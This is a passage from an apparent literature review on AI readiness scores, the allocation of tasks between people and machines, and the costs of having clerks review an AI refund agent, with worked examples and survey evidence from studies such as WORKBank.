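In contrast, *From Vision to Validation* (2025), which constructs an index of AI adoption for the Gulf states, found almost no link between organisational readiness and AI outcomes. The coefficient was 0.016 (p = 0.907), compared with 0.657 for technical infrastructure and 0.206 for the governance environment. The paper suggests that infrastructure and clear policies may outweigh broader readiness factors or mediate their effect.

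This is weak evidence that readiness does not predict results. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.14, so the data are compatible with any coefficient from roughly −0.25 to 0.28, a range that includes the coefficient for governance. The paper also treats infrastructure and governance as separate from readiness, while most frameworks count them as part of it. Atobishi and Nosratabadi use "readiness" for something closer to this paper's "technical infrastructure", so the two studies may differ mainly in terminology.

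Two studies of adoption have stronger designs, although neither uses an AI readiness score. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, used a repeated UK survey of the same firms. Firms with higher management scores at the start were more likely to adopt AI, even after adjusting for age, size, industry and location. Because the management scores came first, AI adoption cannot have produced them. Something else, such as an ambitious owner, could still have caused both.

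*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses records instead of opinions to measure its outcome, the date on which a public company first adopted OpenAI's enterprise product. Companies with larger accumulated spending on sales and administration per employee, which economists often use as a rough measure of organisational capital, were more likely to adopt. A company with twice as much of this capital was about 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year (coefficient 0.020). When technology companies and those with high research spending were excluded, the coefficient fell to 0.010 and was no longer statistically significant. The records also omit companies that bought AI from other providers.

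Neither study looks beyond adoption, and a firm can adopt AI without benefiting from it. No study appears to have scored firms on AI readiness and then followed them to see how well their AI worked. Validation of the scoring tools is also patchy. *Technology readiness and the organizational journey towards AI adoption* (Uren and Edwards, 2023) cites a 2021 review of 15 AI maturity models, which concluded that only half had been rigorously validated.

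### One person, seventeen challenges

The surveys of executives compare one respondent with another, so they cannot easily separate a firm's readiness from how its executive tends to answer survey questions. *Ready for What?*, by Peng Wang and six colleagues at British universities, partly avoids this problem by having each person rate many uses of AI.

The researchers recruited 982 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants saw up to 17 cards, each describing a challenge for AI or robotics. Thirteen concerned applications in biomedicine, manufacturing and hospitality, such as medical diagnostics, battery quality control and robot chefs. Three were about cyber security and one about ethics. Participants rated each challenge's significance, complexity and readiness from 1 to 5. This produced 15,200 usable sets of ratings, and 864 people completed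 all 17 cards.

The analysis splits each complexity rating into the person's average across all the cards and how far their rating of that card is above or below that average. Someone who averages 3.7 and gives robot chefs a 5 has rated them 1.3 points more complex than their average card. The model estimates how each part relates to readiness, controlling for significance, the type of challenge and the person's background.

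When a person rated a challenge one point more complex than they usually did, they rated its readiness about 0.21 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.175 to 0.235). There was no clear link between people's average ratings of complexity and readiness. Average readiness ratings were only 0.05 points lower for each extra point of average complexity (p = 0.29), and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.04. The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference between these results is unlikely to be due to chance.

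The within-person result was the same among people who completed every card, but it fell to about 0.17 when the researchers removed all stable differences between people and between cards. It varied by subject, from about 0.30 in hospitality to 0.07 in cyber security.

An effect of 0.21 on a five-point scale is modest. A typical participant's highest and lowest readiness ratings were three points apart, so complexity explains only part of why people rated some challenges as much readier than others. The relationship may also be nonlinear. Among challenges that people considered highly significant, 76% of those with the lowest complexity rating had a readiness rating of 4 or 5. This share fell to about 45% at the middle of the complexity scale and then barely changed.

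Most readiness surveys have one respondent per firm and ask about AI in general, so they compare people with each other. In this study, that comparison would have almost entirely missed the link with complexity.

It is unclear how far these results apply to firms. In the survey, readiness meant "current community preparedness and available resources", and the researchers did not define the community. Only 31 of the 982 participants worked in manufacturing and 15 in tourism, so few of those judging factory robots or robot chefs worked in the relevant industry. The researchers also did not audit any companies. The study therefore does not justify using the figure of 0.21 in a firm's assessment, or show that simplifying a system would make a firm readier for it.

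The study's design is more applicable to the retailer than its numbers are. If people distinguish this sharply between robot chefs and travel assistants, the retailer's clerks probably distinguish between refunding an unopened kettle and judging a photograph of a broken vase. Asking them about each task would capture this difference, which a general question about whether the company is ready for AI would miss. This is indirect evidence for assessing readiness separately for each system.

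### Who fills in the form

Readiness scores may be unreliable because organisations score themselves. A manager has a reason to score high when seeking a budget for AI, and low when seeking one for repairs.

Even without such motives, the score depends on who is asked. *Whose readiness counts?* (Wang, 2026), a second paper on the same survey, found that people with a computer-science background rated manufacturing 0.55 points readier than non-technical people did. Engineers, who might be expected to know more about factories, gave almost the same ratings as non-technical people. Replacing half of a non-technical panel with computer scientists would raise its average by about 0.27 points, even if no factory had changed.

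Wang also estimated where the differences in ratings came from. Stable differences between respondents accounted for 32.7% of the variation, and differences between the 17 challenges for only 7.3%. The other 60% combined people's reactions to particular challenges with measurement error. Wang could not separate the two because each person rated each challenge only once. Wang recommends that assessments report the average along with who the respondents were and how much they disagreed.

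This also limits surveys within a single company. In their master's thesis, *Organizational AI Readiness*, Anwar and Stenqvist (2026) modelled the answers of 82 people at one electronics manufacturer. All 82 were describing the same organisation, so much of the difference between their scores may reflect their departments or temperaments.

Designers of assessments have tried to make self-rating more honest. MITRE requires evidence to be recorded, which makes an inflated answer easier to challenge, but one person may carry out a small assessment alone and no outsider has to review it. Naheed and colleagues go further and have researchers interview staff and assign the ratings. In their example, an IT department says data flows smoothly, then mentions that one part of the firm still works by hand. The department would probably have given itself a high score, but an interviewer can take the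 exception into account. Interviews cost more, and the researchers' judgement then affects the score.

### Two answers from one respondent

Common-method bias is the false or inflated correlation that arises when the same person reports both cause and effect on the same form. Some people choose high numbers for everything, and some give higher ratings because they are in a good mood that day. Either can make readiness appear to predict performance.

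In Wang's data, people's readiness ratings for ethics and for cyber security had a correlation of 0.52, which fell to 0.11 after Wang removed each person's general tendency to rate high or low. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because a person's ratings measured against their own average must sum to zero, which lowers the correlations between them. But much of the original correlation seems to have come from the raters' general tendencies. Researchers cannot make this correction when a survey collects only one readiness rating and one performance rating from each executive.

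Repeated rating doesn't completely remove the bias either. In *Ready for What?*, adding people's trust, confidence and similar feelings about each application roughly doubled the share of variation in readiness that the model explained, from 21% to 43%. The gain was just as large for participants the researchers left out when fitting the model. But, as the paper acknowledges, those participants had also given all their ratings on the same card at the same moment. The best remedy is to measure the outcome using another source, such as OpenAI's adoption records or, for the retailer, the number of refunds it later had to correct.

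### Whether success comes first

Readiness scores could also correlate with results because success raises the scores. A firm that profits from an early project can afford better data and more training, and its managers may rate their preparations more favourably in hindsight.

Industry surveys rarely rule out reverse causation. *AI early adopters gain edge as readiness gap widens* (Williams, 2026) reported on a survey of 1,735 executives by two accounting bodies and North Carolina State University. Organisations that had integrated AI into their business models were more likely to report strategic gains and stronger oversight of AI risks. Integration and oversight may have produced the gains, but it is equally possible that firms which saw gains went on to integrate AI further and could pay for more oversight.

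Not all readiness researchers deny this. The experts interviewed by Jöhnk and colleagues saw readiness and adoption as building on each other, which makes a one-off survey even less useful for deciding whether to prepare before deploying or to learn by deploying. Poquiz and Nguyen reply more convincingly by measuring firms first and then waiting to see their results, and researchers could apply this approach to AI readiness scores.

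### Indices from companies with something to sell

Many of the largest readiness surveys come from companies that sell technology or advice. McClure and Gerdau, for example, draw on Cisco's AI Readiness Index, which has 7,985 respondents. Cisco sells networking equipment and benefits if customers conclude that their networks are inadequate. The large sample makes the results more precise, but it doesn't correct any bias in the questions Cisco chose or the thresholds it set.

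Independent tools are also partly subject to this influence. Bloedorn and colleagues based MITRE's model partly on a systematic review of commercial maturity models. Their introduction also repeats a finding from a 2020 study by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consultancy BCG that building AI infrastructure, talent and strategy raises the likelihood of significant financial benefits by 19%. BCG advises companies on such matters, and survey data can seldom justify a causal claim like this one.

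Earley's test is that two people scoring the same organisation should arrive at the same number. This is sensible, and many tools would probably fail it, but two assessors could agree exactly on a score that doesn't predict results. Companies that have scored thousands of organisations are well placed to check whether scores predict results, by publishing the old scores alongside how well those organisations' AI systems later worked.

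## How theory divides tasks between people and machines

Even if a readiness score predicted success with AI, the online retailer would still have to decide which refunds its agent may pay without involving a clerk. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision, which they call function allocation, since the 1950s, and economists have recently built models of it.

### What people and machines each do better

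Research on function allocation began with air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, advised a US government board on what people should do in future control systems. They listed six abilities at which people appeared better than machines: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines appeared better at responding quickly and with force, doing routine work reliably, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and handling many things at once.

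A designer who takes the list literally gives each function to whichever side performs it better. The retailer's agent would count the days since delivery, and a clerk would judge the photograph of a broken vase. But an agent that can read a complaint and work out which policy applies already does several things listed as human strengths. Fitts and colleagues compared people only with "present-day machines" and wrote that they could not foresee what future machines would do.

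The rest of their chapter is more useful to the retailer than the list. They described four possible systems, ranging from fully automatic control to one in which people make most decisions with the help of better displays. They distrusted the version in which a person only watches an automatic system. People become bored and inattentive when little happens, and someone who takes over in an emergency needs to know what was happening just before it.

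They proposed the reverse, that machines should monitor people and block dangerous actions, such as assigning two aircraft to the same space. The retailer could similarly use a payment system that blocks a second payment for the same order, whether an agent or a clerk requests it.

Engineers kept using the Fitts list despite early criticism. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) cites a 1997 review in which it was still the most widely used technique of its kind. Fitts himself had called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. A year later, Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in such lists were correct but objected to comparing people with machines at all. He argued that if someone can describe a person's work in the same terms as a machine's, a machine can replace the person. In his view,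 people and machines complement each other, and designers should plan how the two will work together.

Dekker and Woods (2002) took the objection further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that methods for deciding who does what cannot improve coordination between people and automation, because automation changes the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask instead, "How do we make them get along together?"

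Arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose four in five refund requests are easy and cost $5 each in clerk time, while the fifth costs $20, for an average of $8. If the retailer gives the easy requests to the agent, it saves $5 on each, less than the $8 average. Its clerks then handle only the $20 requests, and new clerks have no easy ones to learn on.

De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of complementarity give no explicit answer about whether to automate a function. This is a fair objection, since the retailer still has to set the agent's permissions. They also argue that the list captures the most important regularity of automation, that people automate what machines do better, but they treat it as an explanation of past allocations, not a guide to new ones. Superior performance also does not settle who should do a task, because a clerk may be more accurate than the agent on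 every refund and still be too expensive for the small ones.

### Automating part of a task

A designer does not have to give a whole task to one side. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. As Parasuraman and colleagues describe it, each stage can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. The retailer could therefore automate two kinds of refund differently:

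| Stage | Unopened item returned on time | Vase reported broken |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Agent finds the order and the warehouse record | Agent collects the order, message and photograph |
| Analysing it | Agent compares the dates with the policy | Agent lists the evidence for and against the claim |
| Choosing an action | Agent decides | Agent proposes, clerk decides |
| Carrying it out | Agent pays, and staff can reverse the payment | Agent pays after the clerk approves |

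The model builds on a ten-point scale of automation that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Near the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, which is review before action. One step higher, the person has a limited time to veto the action. Higher still, the computer acts and then informs the person, which is closer to monitoring. Researchers have since written similar scales of autonomy for AI agents.

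To choose a level for each stage, a designer first considers how it would affect the workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills of the people involved. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do. This is a sensible order for discussing a design, but two designers could follow it and reach different answers.

The model may also predict poorly outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agreed that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted researchers to move away from artificial tasks and study the problems that designers of real systems face. For the retailer, the four stages are more useful as a checklist than as a prediction of how its clerks will behave.

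### What automation leaves for people

The best-known account of what happens to the workers who remain after automation is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about industrial plants whose operators watch an automatic system and take over when it fails.

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators get the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection with little support. They have to step in when something has gone wrong and the work is hardest. By then their skills have faded from lack of practice, and they may not know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, which someone answering an alarm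 has no time to do.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, even attentive operators have no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to reject.

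Bainbridge's advice depended on how a process fails. A system should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Very fast failures need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. Where people must take over, they need regular practice. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they have the fewest chances to intervene.

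An hour without refunds harms almost nobody, so the retailer could have the payment system stop the agent whenever refunds reach twice their usual daily total, without waiting for a clerk to notice.

A refund clerk also has more time than a chemical plant operator, because nothing goes out of control while the clerk studies a damage claim. Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. The warning about attention applies more to monitoring, in which someone may watch the agent pay hundreds of correct refunds in a row. Attention can also lapse when a person reviews each decision before the agent acts. If the agent is right 98% of the time, the reviewer will see about 49 correct decisions for every mistake, and may start approving everything. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

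Checking can also make the whole system perform worse. Bainbridge mentions a study in which performance fell when operators had a computer to help them, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger, and apply the idea to training and procedures as well as automation. A retailer that adds an item to the reviewer's checklist after every bad refund may leave the reviewer less time to look at the photograph.

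### Correcting errors where they start

Socio-technical researchers, who had seen technology break up working groups in the coal mines, also wrote principles for designing work. Albert Cherns set out nine in *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* (1976). One is to control variances, or unplanned departures from what should happen, as close as possible to where they arise. Cherns preferred people to inspect their own work instead of passing it to a separate inspection department, so that they could learn from their mistakes.

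When the refund agent picks the wrong one of two lamp orders, the best time to correct the mistake is before the agent applies the policy. The agent could ask the customer to confirm the order number.

Another of Cherns's principles is to specify no more than is essential. The retailer might specify which payments need approval and let clerks decide how to investigate them. Cherns also wanted information to go first to the people who have to act on it. Fitts and colleagues had made a similar suggestion for air traffic control, where pilots know how much fuel they have and ground controllers know what other traffic is coming.

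Chris Clegg's *Sociotechnical principles for system design* (2000) extended the list to nineteen principles. One is that design includes allocating tasks between people and machines and among people. Another is that systems should make problems visible. An agent that writes equally confident notes about certain and doubtful claims would violate this principle, even if its decisions were usually right.

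These principles come from experience with workplaces and from the authors' values, not from experiments that compared different ways of dividing tasks. They help a designer notice where a clerk will lack information or authority, but they do not show whether a check is worth doing.

### A cost rule for refunds

A simple calculation can show when a check is worthwhile. The figures here are hypothetical. Let L be the loss in dollars from one wrong decision. For a refund paid by mistake, L is roughly the amount paid. For a refund wrongly refused, L might include the value of the customer's future orders.

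Suppose a person working alone costs $8 per request and errs 1% of the time. The agent costs $0.20 and errs 2% of the time. Having a clerk review the agent's decision adds $2 and catches 30% of its errors, so 1.4% of the decisions are still wrong. The expected cost of each arrangement is:

- Person alone: 8 + 0.01L
- Agent alone: 0.20 + 0.02L
- Agent with review: 2.20 + 0.014L

Review prevents an average loss of 0.006L and costs $2, so it pays for itself once L exceeds 2 ÷ 0.006, or about $333. A person working alone costs $5.80 more than an agent with review but has an error rate 0.4 percentage points lower, so the person becomes the cheapest choice once L exceeds 5.80 ÷ 0.004, or $1,450. The agent should work alone when L is below $333 and with review when L is between $333 and $1,450. A person should do the task alone when L is above $1,450.

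The middle range disappears if reviewers catch only 10% of errors. Review then costs 2.20 + 0.018L and is never the cheapest option. The boundary runs directly between the agent and the person, at $780. This table gives the expected cost per request:

| Loss from a wrong decision | Agent alone | Review catching 30% | Review catching 10% | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1.20 | $2.90 | $3.10 | $8.50 |
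| $500 | $10.20 | $9.20 | $11.20 | $13.00 |
| $1,000 | $20.20 | $16.20 | $20.20 | $18.00 |
| $2,000 | $40.20 | $30.20 | $38.20 | $28.00 |

With the other figures unchanged, review is not the best choice for any refund if reviewers catch less than about 13% of errors. If they catch half, the reviewed agent is as accurate as a person and costs less, so a person working alone is never the best choice. A retailer that wrongly assumes its clerks catch most mistakes could therefore send its most serious cases to a reviewed agent when a person working alone would be better. A company can measure the catch rate by planting errors, as experimenters do.

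The agent's error rate matters at least as much, and it will differ between kinds of refund. Suppose the agent gets 10% of damage claims wrong and the other figures stay the same. It should then work alone only for losses up to about $67, and with review for losses up to about $97. A person should handle anything above that. A claim for a damaged $80 vase would need review, even though a refund for an unopened $80 kettle would not. If the agent's error rate were 1%, the same as a person's, the retailer would never need a person to work alone, although review would still be worth its cost for losses above about $667.

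The agent's price has little effect on these boundaries. If the agent were free, the boundary between review and a person would rise only from $1,450 to $1,500, and the boundary between the agent and review would not move. If reviews cost half as much, the retailer could start reviewing at $167 instead of $333.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that correcting an error costs nothing once a reviewer has caught it. Reviewers catch errors in 0.6% of requests, so even if a clerk redid each of those at full cost, the average cost would rise by only about five cents.

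It also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. This assumption matters much more because correct decisions outnumber errors by 49 to 1. If reviewers wrongly overturned one correct decision in 285, and each such mistake also cost L, review would never be the cheapest option. If they overturned about one in 163, they would create as many errors as they removed. A company that counts only the errors its reviewers catch could miss the ones they introduce.

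The cost rule also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and an average error costs $50. If 2% of decisions go wrong at random, the retailer loses about $10,000 every month. If the agent works perfectly for 49 months and then a faulty policy file makes every decision wrong in the fiftieth, the average error rate is the same but the retailer loses $500,000 in one month. The cost rule does not distinguish between the two patterns. A small company that could not survive a loss that large should cap the agent's daily payments, even if its average losses are too low to justify supervising it.

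However, errors that occur all at once are easier to notice. A clerk who checked 20 refunds on the first day of the faulty month would find all 20 wrong, and the retailer could stop the agent. In an ordinary month, a sample of that size would often contain no errors. Random samples and automatic limits therefore protect well against a fault that affects many refunds at once, while individual review is better suited to scattered mistakes.

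The agent and its reviewer can also make correlated errors. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary of a complaint will probably believe whatever the agent misread. The clerk could miss nearly all such errors, even while catching others well. Giving the clerk the original message makes the two judgements more independent, but reviewing it takes longer and so costs more.

The rule has no separate option for monitoring. Suppose watching payments costs ten cents a request and lets staff reverse 30% of errors in full. Monitoring would then cost 0.30 + 0.014L, which is always $1.90 less than review. It would be cheaper than the agent alone for losses above about $17, and cheaper than a person alone for losses up to $1,925. If the money cannot be recovered, monitoring costs 0.30 + 0.02L and the ten cents are wasted.

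When an error cannot be reversed, there is therefore a stronger case for reviewing the agent's action beforehand or giving the task to a person, even if the agent's error rate is the same. Some losses are also hard to measure in dollars. The retailer can estimate what a wrongly refunded lamp costs, but falsely accusing a customer of fraud may cause the customer harm that the retailer's estimate leaves out.

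The retailer also has to know L before choosing an arrangement. If the agent routes cases by price alone, it will treat a $30 refund request as trivial even when the request mentions an injury.

### Who has the final say

The cost rule treats the clerk's catch rate as fixed, but clerks may work less carefully once an AI makes most of the decisions. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can give the final decision to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choices match the organisation's interests more closely. The employee can learn more about the options, but only with effort that the organisation has to motivate. Describing the model, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the danger to people falling "asleep at the wheel".

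For example, suppose investigating a damage claim takes effort that a clerk values at $0.50, and acting on the findings is worth $2 to the clerk. A clerk who always has the final say will investigate. But if the agent's decision stands in nine cases out of ten whatever the clerk finds, and the clerk cannot tell in advance which ones, investigating is worth only $0.20 on average. The clerk then stops investigating, even in the one case out of ten where the findings would have affected the decision.

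Athey and colleagues show that an organisation is more likely to let the employee decide when it wants the employee to make the effort to pay attention. It also invests less in the AI's reliability and may adopt a biased AI. A less reliable AI leaves more for the employee to do, so the employee has more reason to pay attention.

The model gives a good reason not to let the agent overrule clerks on claims that need investigation. Making the agent less reliable on purpose is harder to justify for refunds, because some of its mistakes would harm customers. Bainbridge also warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. The argument is also weak where a clerk's effort would reveal nothing new, as with an unopened kettle that the warehouse has already logged.

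### The price of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence by Christian Catalini and colleagues, treats human time as the limiting factor. Its model separates the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying the result. The paper calls the difference between what AI agents can measure and what people can measure the "measurability gap". In the model, AI can produce work faster than people can check it, so the share of work that people can verify becomes a more important limit as automation becomes cheaper.

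The refund example shows the same limit on a small scale. If the $2 for a review pays for three minutes of a clerk's time, reviewing 1,000 requests a day takes 50 hours. Two clerks working seven hours each can review only 280. The retailer then cannot review every request that should be reviewed under the rule, and $2 understates the cost of a review, because checking one request means leaving another unchecked.

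The clerks should start with the refund requests where a review prevents the most loss on average. This amount is the loss from an error multiplied by the agent's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate. If reviewers catch 30% of errors, reviewing a $100 request that the agent gets wrong 10% of the time saves $3 on average, while reviewing a $300 request with a 2% error rate saves only $1.80. Reviewing the largest refunds first would therefore waste some of the clerks' time.

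The time spent on checking today also affects who will be able to check later. If the agent takes all the simple refunds, new clerks will lose the work that taught their predecessors to judge hard ones. Catalini and colleagues include a "missing junior loop" among their model's dynamics. In 1983, Bainbridge raised a similar worry that automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose skills the next generation would not have. Neither argument shows how fast the skills would disappear at a refund desk, where a new clerk may need weeks of practice rather than years.

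### Chains of tasks

The cost rule applies to one decision at a time, but the steps before and after a task can change whether a person or an AI should do it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. For each step, a firm can use a person, an AI whose output a person verifies, or an AI working unsupervised inside a chain of AI steps. A person must always verify a lone AI step but doesn't have to check the intermediate results in a chain.

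Suppose a clerk's time on three consecutive refund steps costs the retailer $1.50, $0.70 and $1.50. The agent can do each step for almost nothing, but checking any one of them costs $1. If the retailer considers the steps separately, it gives the first and third to the agent with a check and leaves the second to the clerk, for a total of $2.70. If the agent does all three and the clerk checks only the final result, the total is $1, or $2 if the final check takes twice as long.

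The agent now does the middle step, even though a clerk would do it more cheaply than an agent with a check. Comparative advantage, the principle of giving each step to whoever is relatively better at it, can therefore fail in the model. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, the gains from AI also depend on whether the steps it does well are next to each other. A job in which every second step needs a person has few chains, so a firm gains less from AI than it would if the same number of suitable steps were adjacent.

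Demirer and colleagues report evidence for three predictions of the model. Steps that AI carries out tend to occur in chains. Jobs whose AI-suitable steps are scattered use AI for less of the work. AI is also more likely to carry out a step if it carries out a neighbouring one. But neighbouring steps are often similar, which could explain some of the clustering, so the pattern supports the model but does not prove that firms form chains to save on checking.

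Chains also conflict with Cherns's advice to correct errors where they arise. If each of five steps independently has a 2% chance of going wrong, almost 10% of the finished results will contain an error. The final reviewer has to find errors from every earlier step, including the wrong lamp order at the beginning. Removing the intermediate checks makes sense when the reviewer can see such errors in the final result, for example because the reply to the customer shows the order number beside the original message. If the errors aren't visible there, an early check may be worth the dollar it costs.

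### Tasks whose quality multiplies

Another reason not to judge tasks separately is that one bad step can ruin the rest. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, traces the idea to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer named his O-ring theory after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such a model, the quality scores of the tasks are multiplied together, so excellent work on one task cannot make up for a zero on another.

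Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Suppose a clerk has six minutes for three tasks on a damage claim and spends two on each. If the quality of each task equals the minutes spent on it, the overall quality is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. If the agent then does one task at a quality of 1, half the clerk's, the clerk can spend three minutes on each of the others, and the overall quality rises to 3 × 3 × 1, or 9.

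The gain depends on the clerk keeping the saved time. If the retailer instead cuts the time per claim to four minutes, the result falls to 2 × 2 × 1, or 4, half its level before the agent was introduced. The same automation can therefore improve or damage a service depending on how managers use the hours it frees, which is one point on which the economics and the socio-technical tradition agree.

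Because task qualities multiply, it can also make sense to automate several tasks together or none of them. Suppose a job consists of two tasks, each with a quality of 0.5, so the overall quality is 0.25. A machine could raise the quality of either task to 0.9, and each machine costs the equivalent of 0.25 units of output. Automating one task raises output by 0.20, which is less than the machine costs. Automating both raises it by 0.56 at a cost of 0.50. An organisation that piloted only one machine would wrongly conclude that automation did not pay.

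Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise when a firm automates part of a job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, exposure indices, which add up the automation risks of a job's separate tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace. The result holds only if the quality of the tasks multiplies. In the refund job it probably does for finding the right order and judging the claim, since a mistake in either produces a wrong payment, but a clumsy sentence in the reply does not cancel a correct refund.

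## Which tasks workers and experts would hand to AI: evidence from task ratings

A retailer that wants to apply the cost rule needs an error rate for each task, which it can get only by trying the agent out. Ratings are quicker to collect. Researchers divide occupations into tasks and have workers, AI experts or language models rate each one. Most take their tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do. One recent version has 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations. A typical task for ticket agents is tracing lost, delayed or misdirected baggage.

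### Exposure ratings

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, rated O*NET tasks for exposure, meaning whether language models could make people more efficient at them. It estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by AI, and that 19% could have more than half affected.

The exposure measure does not separate AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one, so it does not forecast automation. *GPTs are GPTs* warns that technical feasibility does not guarantee higher productivity or automation. The refund agent could easily write a fluent letter accusing a customer of fraud, so that task is exposed, but the retailer has good reason to keep it with people. In other cases, AI can do a task, but checking its work costs more than using AI saves, or the people who do the task want to keep it.

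### Four reasons to delegate

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed studying "task delegability", or how far people want AI to be involved in a task. They expected it to depend on four factors. Motivation is how much a person enjoys the task, wants to master it or values the result. Difficulty includes the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill required. Risk covers the chance of failure, its potential harm and whether someone has to answer for it. Trust is mainly the belief that the AI can do the task and will act in the person's interest.

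Lubars and Tan collected 100 tasks from research papers, the media and everyday life, and paid people on the Mechanical Turk website to rate one each. Five people rated each task as if they would do it themselves, and another five as if they would ask someone else to do it. Lubars and Tan call the second version the "expert survey", but its respondents were ordinary people imagining themselves as clients.

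Respondents chose from four levels of AI involvement, from none (1) to full automation (4). The most popular was level 2, in which a person leads and AI assists. No task had an average rating of 3.5 or more, the study's threshold for counting a task as one people preferred to automate fully.

Trust in the AI's ability had the strongest correlation with delegability (0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for other people's). Among the task's own characteristics, the need for social skills had the strongest correlation, at about −0.30 in both versions. No component of risk or motivation had a statistically significant correlation after the researchers corrected for running 25 tests. Risk may still matter, because all three of its components had weak negative correlations, between −0.11 and −0.14, in the version about other people's tasks. A survey of about 500 people can easily miss correlations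 this weak under such a strict correction.

People who rated the same task hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.06 for their own tasks and 0.17 for other people's, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the most contentious tasks.

### 844 tasks rated by workers and experts

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) applied task ratings to paid work on a much larger scale. The Stanford team used the language model GPT-4o to pick out O*NET tasks that people can do on a computer. They then recruited workers through two freelance and survey websites and LinkedIn between January and May 2025, and kept only occupations with at least ten respondents. Their database, WORKBank, covers 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks.

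Workers rated only tasks they had done before. They first considered how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their job. They then rated how much they would want AI to do the task for them if it could do so completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Separately, 52 AI researchers and engineers rated how well current AI could automate the tasks, with at least two experts rating each one.

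Both groups also placed each task on the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

| Level | Part played by people |
|---|---|
| H1 | None. The AI handles the task alone |
| H2 | Minimal input |
| H3 | Equal partnership, which does better than either alone |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to succeed |
| H5 | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement |

The scale measures how much people are involved, but not when. A clerk who approves each refund before it is paid and a clerk who watches refunds go out could both be rated H2, although only the first can stop a refund that the retailer would never get back.

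Workers' average rating for automation was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less. In arts, design and media, just 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for higher-value work.

Shao and colleagues combined workers' wishes with experts' ratings of capability to form four zones:

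| | Experts rate AI as more capable | Experts rate AI as less capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want automation more** | "Green light" (43.1% of tasks) | "R&D opportunity" (12.7%) |
| **Workers want automation less** | "Red light" (31.6%) | "Low priority" (12.6%) |

The top row contains about 56% of tasks, although only 46% averaged above 3. The zones therefore count some tasks as wanted that workers rated 3 ("moderately") or lower on average, so the name "green light" overstates workers' support.

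The researchers also matched tasks to AI companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. They found that 41% of the matches fell in the red-light and low-priority zones, and called this a critical mismatch. But those two zones contain 44% of the tasks, so companies that chose tasks at random would have produced much the same figure. The companies seem to choose tasks without regard to workers' wishes.

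### Where workers and experts disagree

Tasks that workers wanted to hand over were only slightly more likely to be ones experts thought AI could do (rank correlation of 0.17). On the Human Agency Scale, the two groups chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than experts did for 47.5%, which Shao and colleagues see as a possible source of friction as AI improves.

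For the remaining quarter or so of tasks, workers chose *less* human involvement than experts thought necessary. Organisations should worry about these tasks too, because staff might willingly hand over work that the AI cannot do properly without them.

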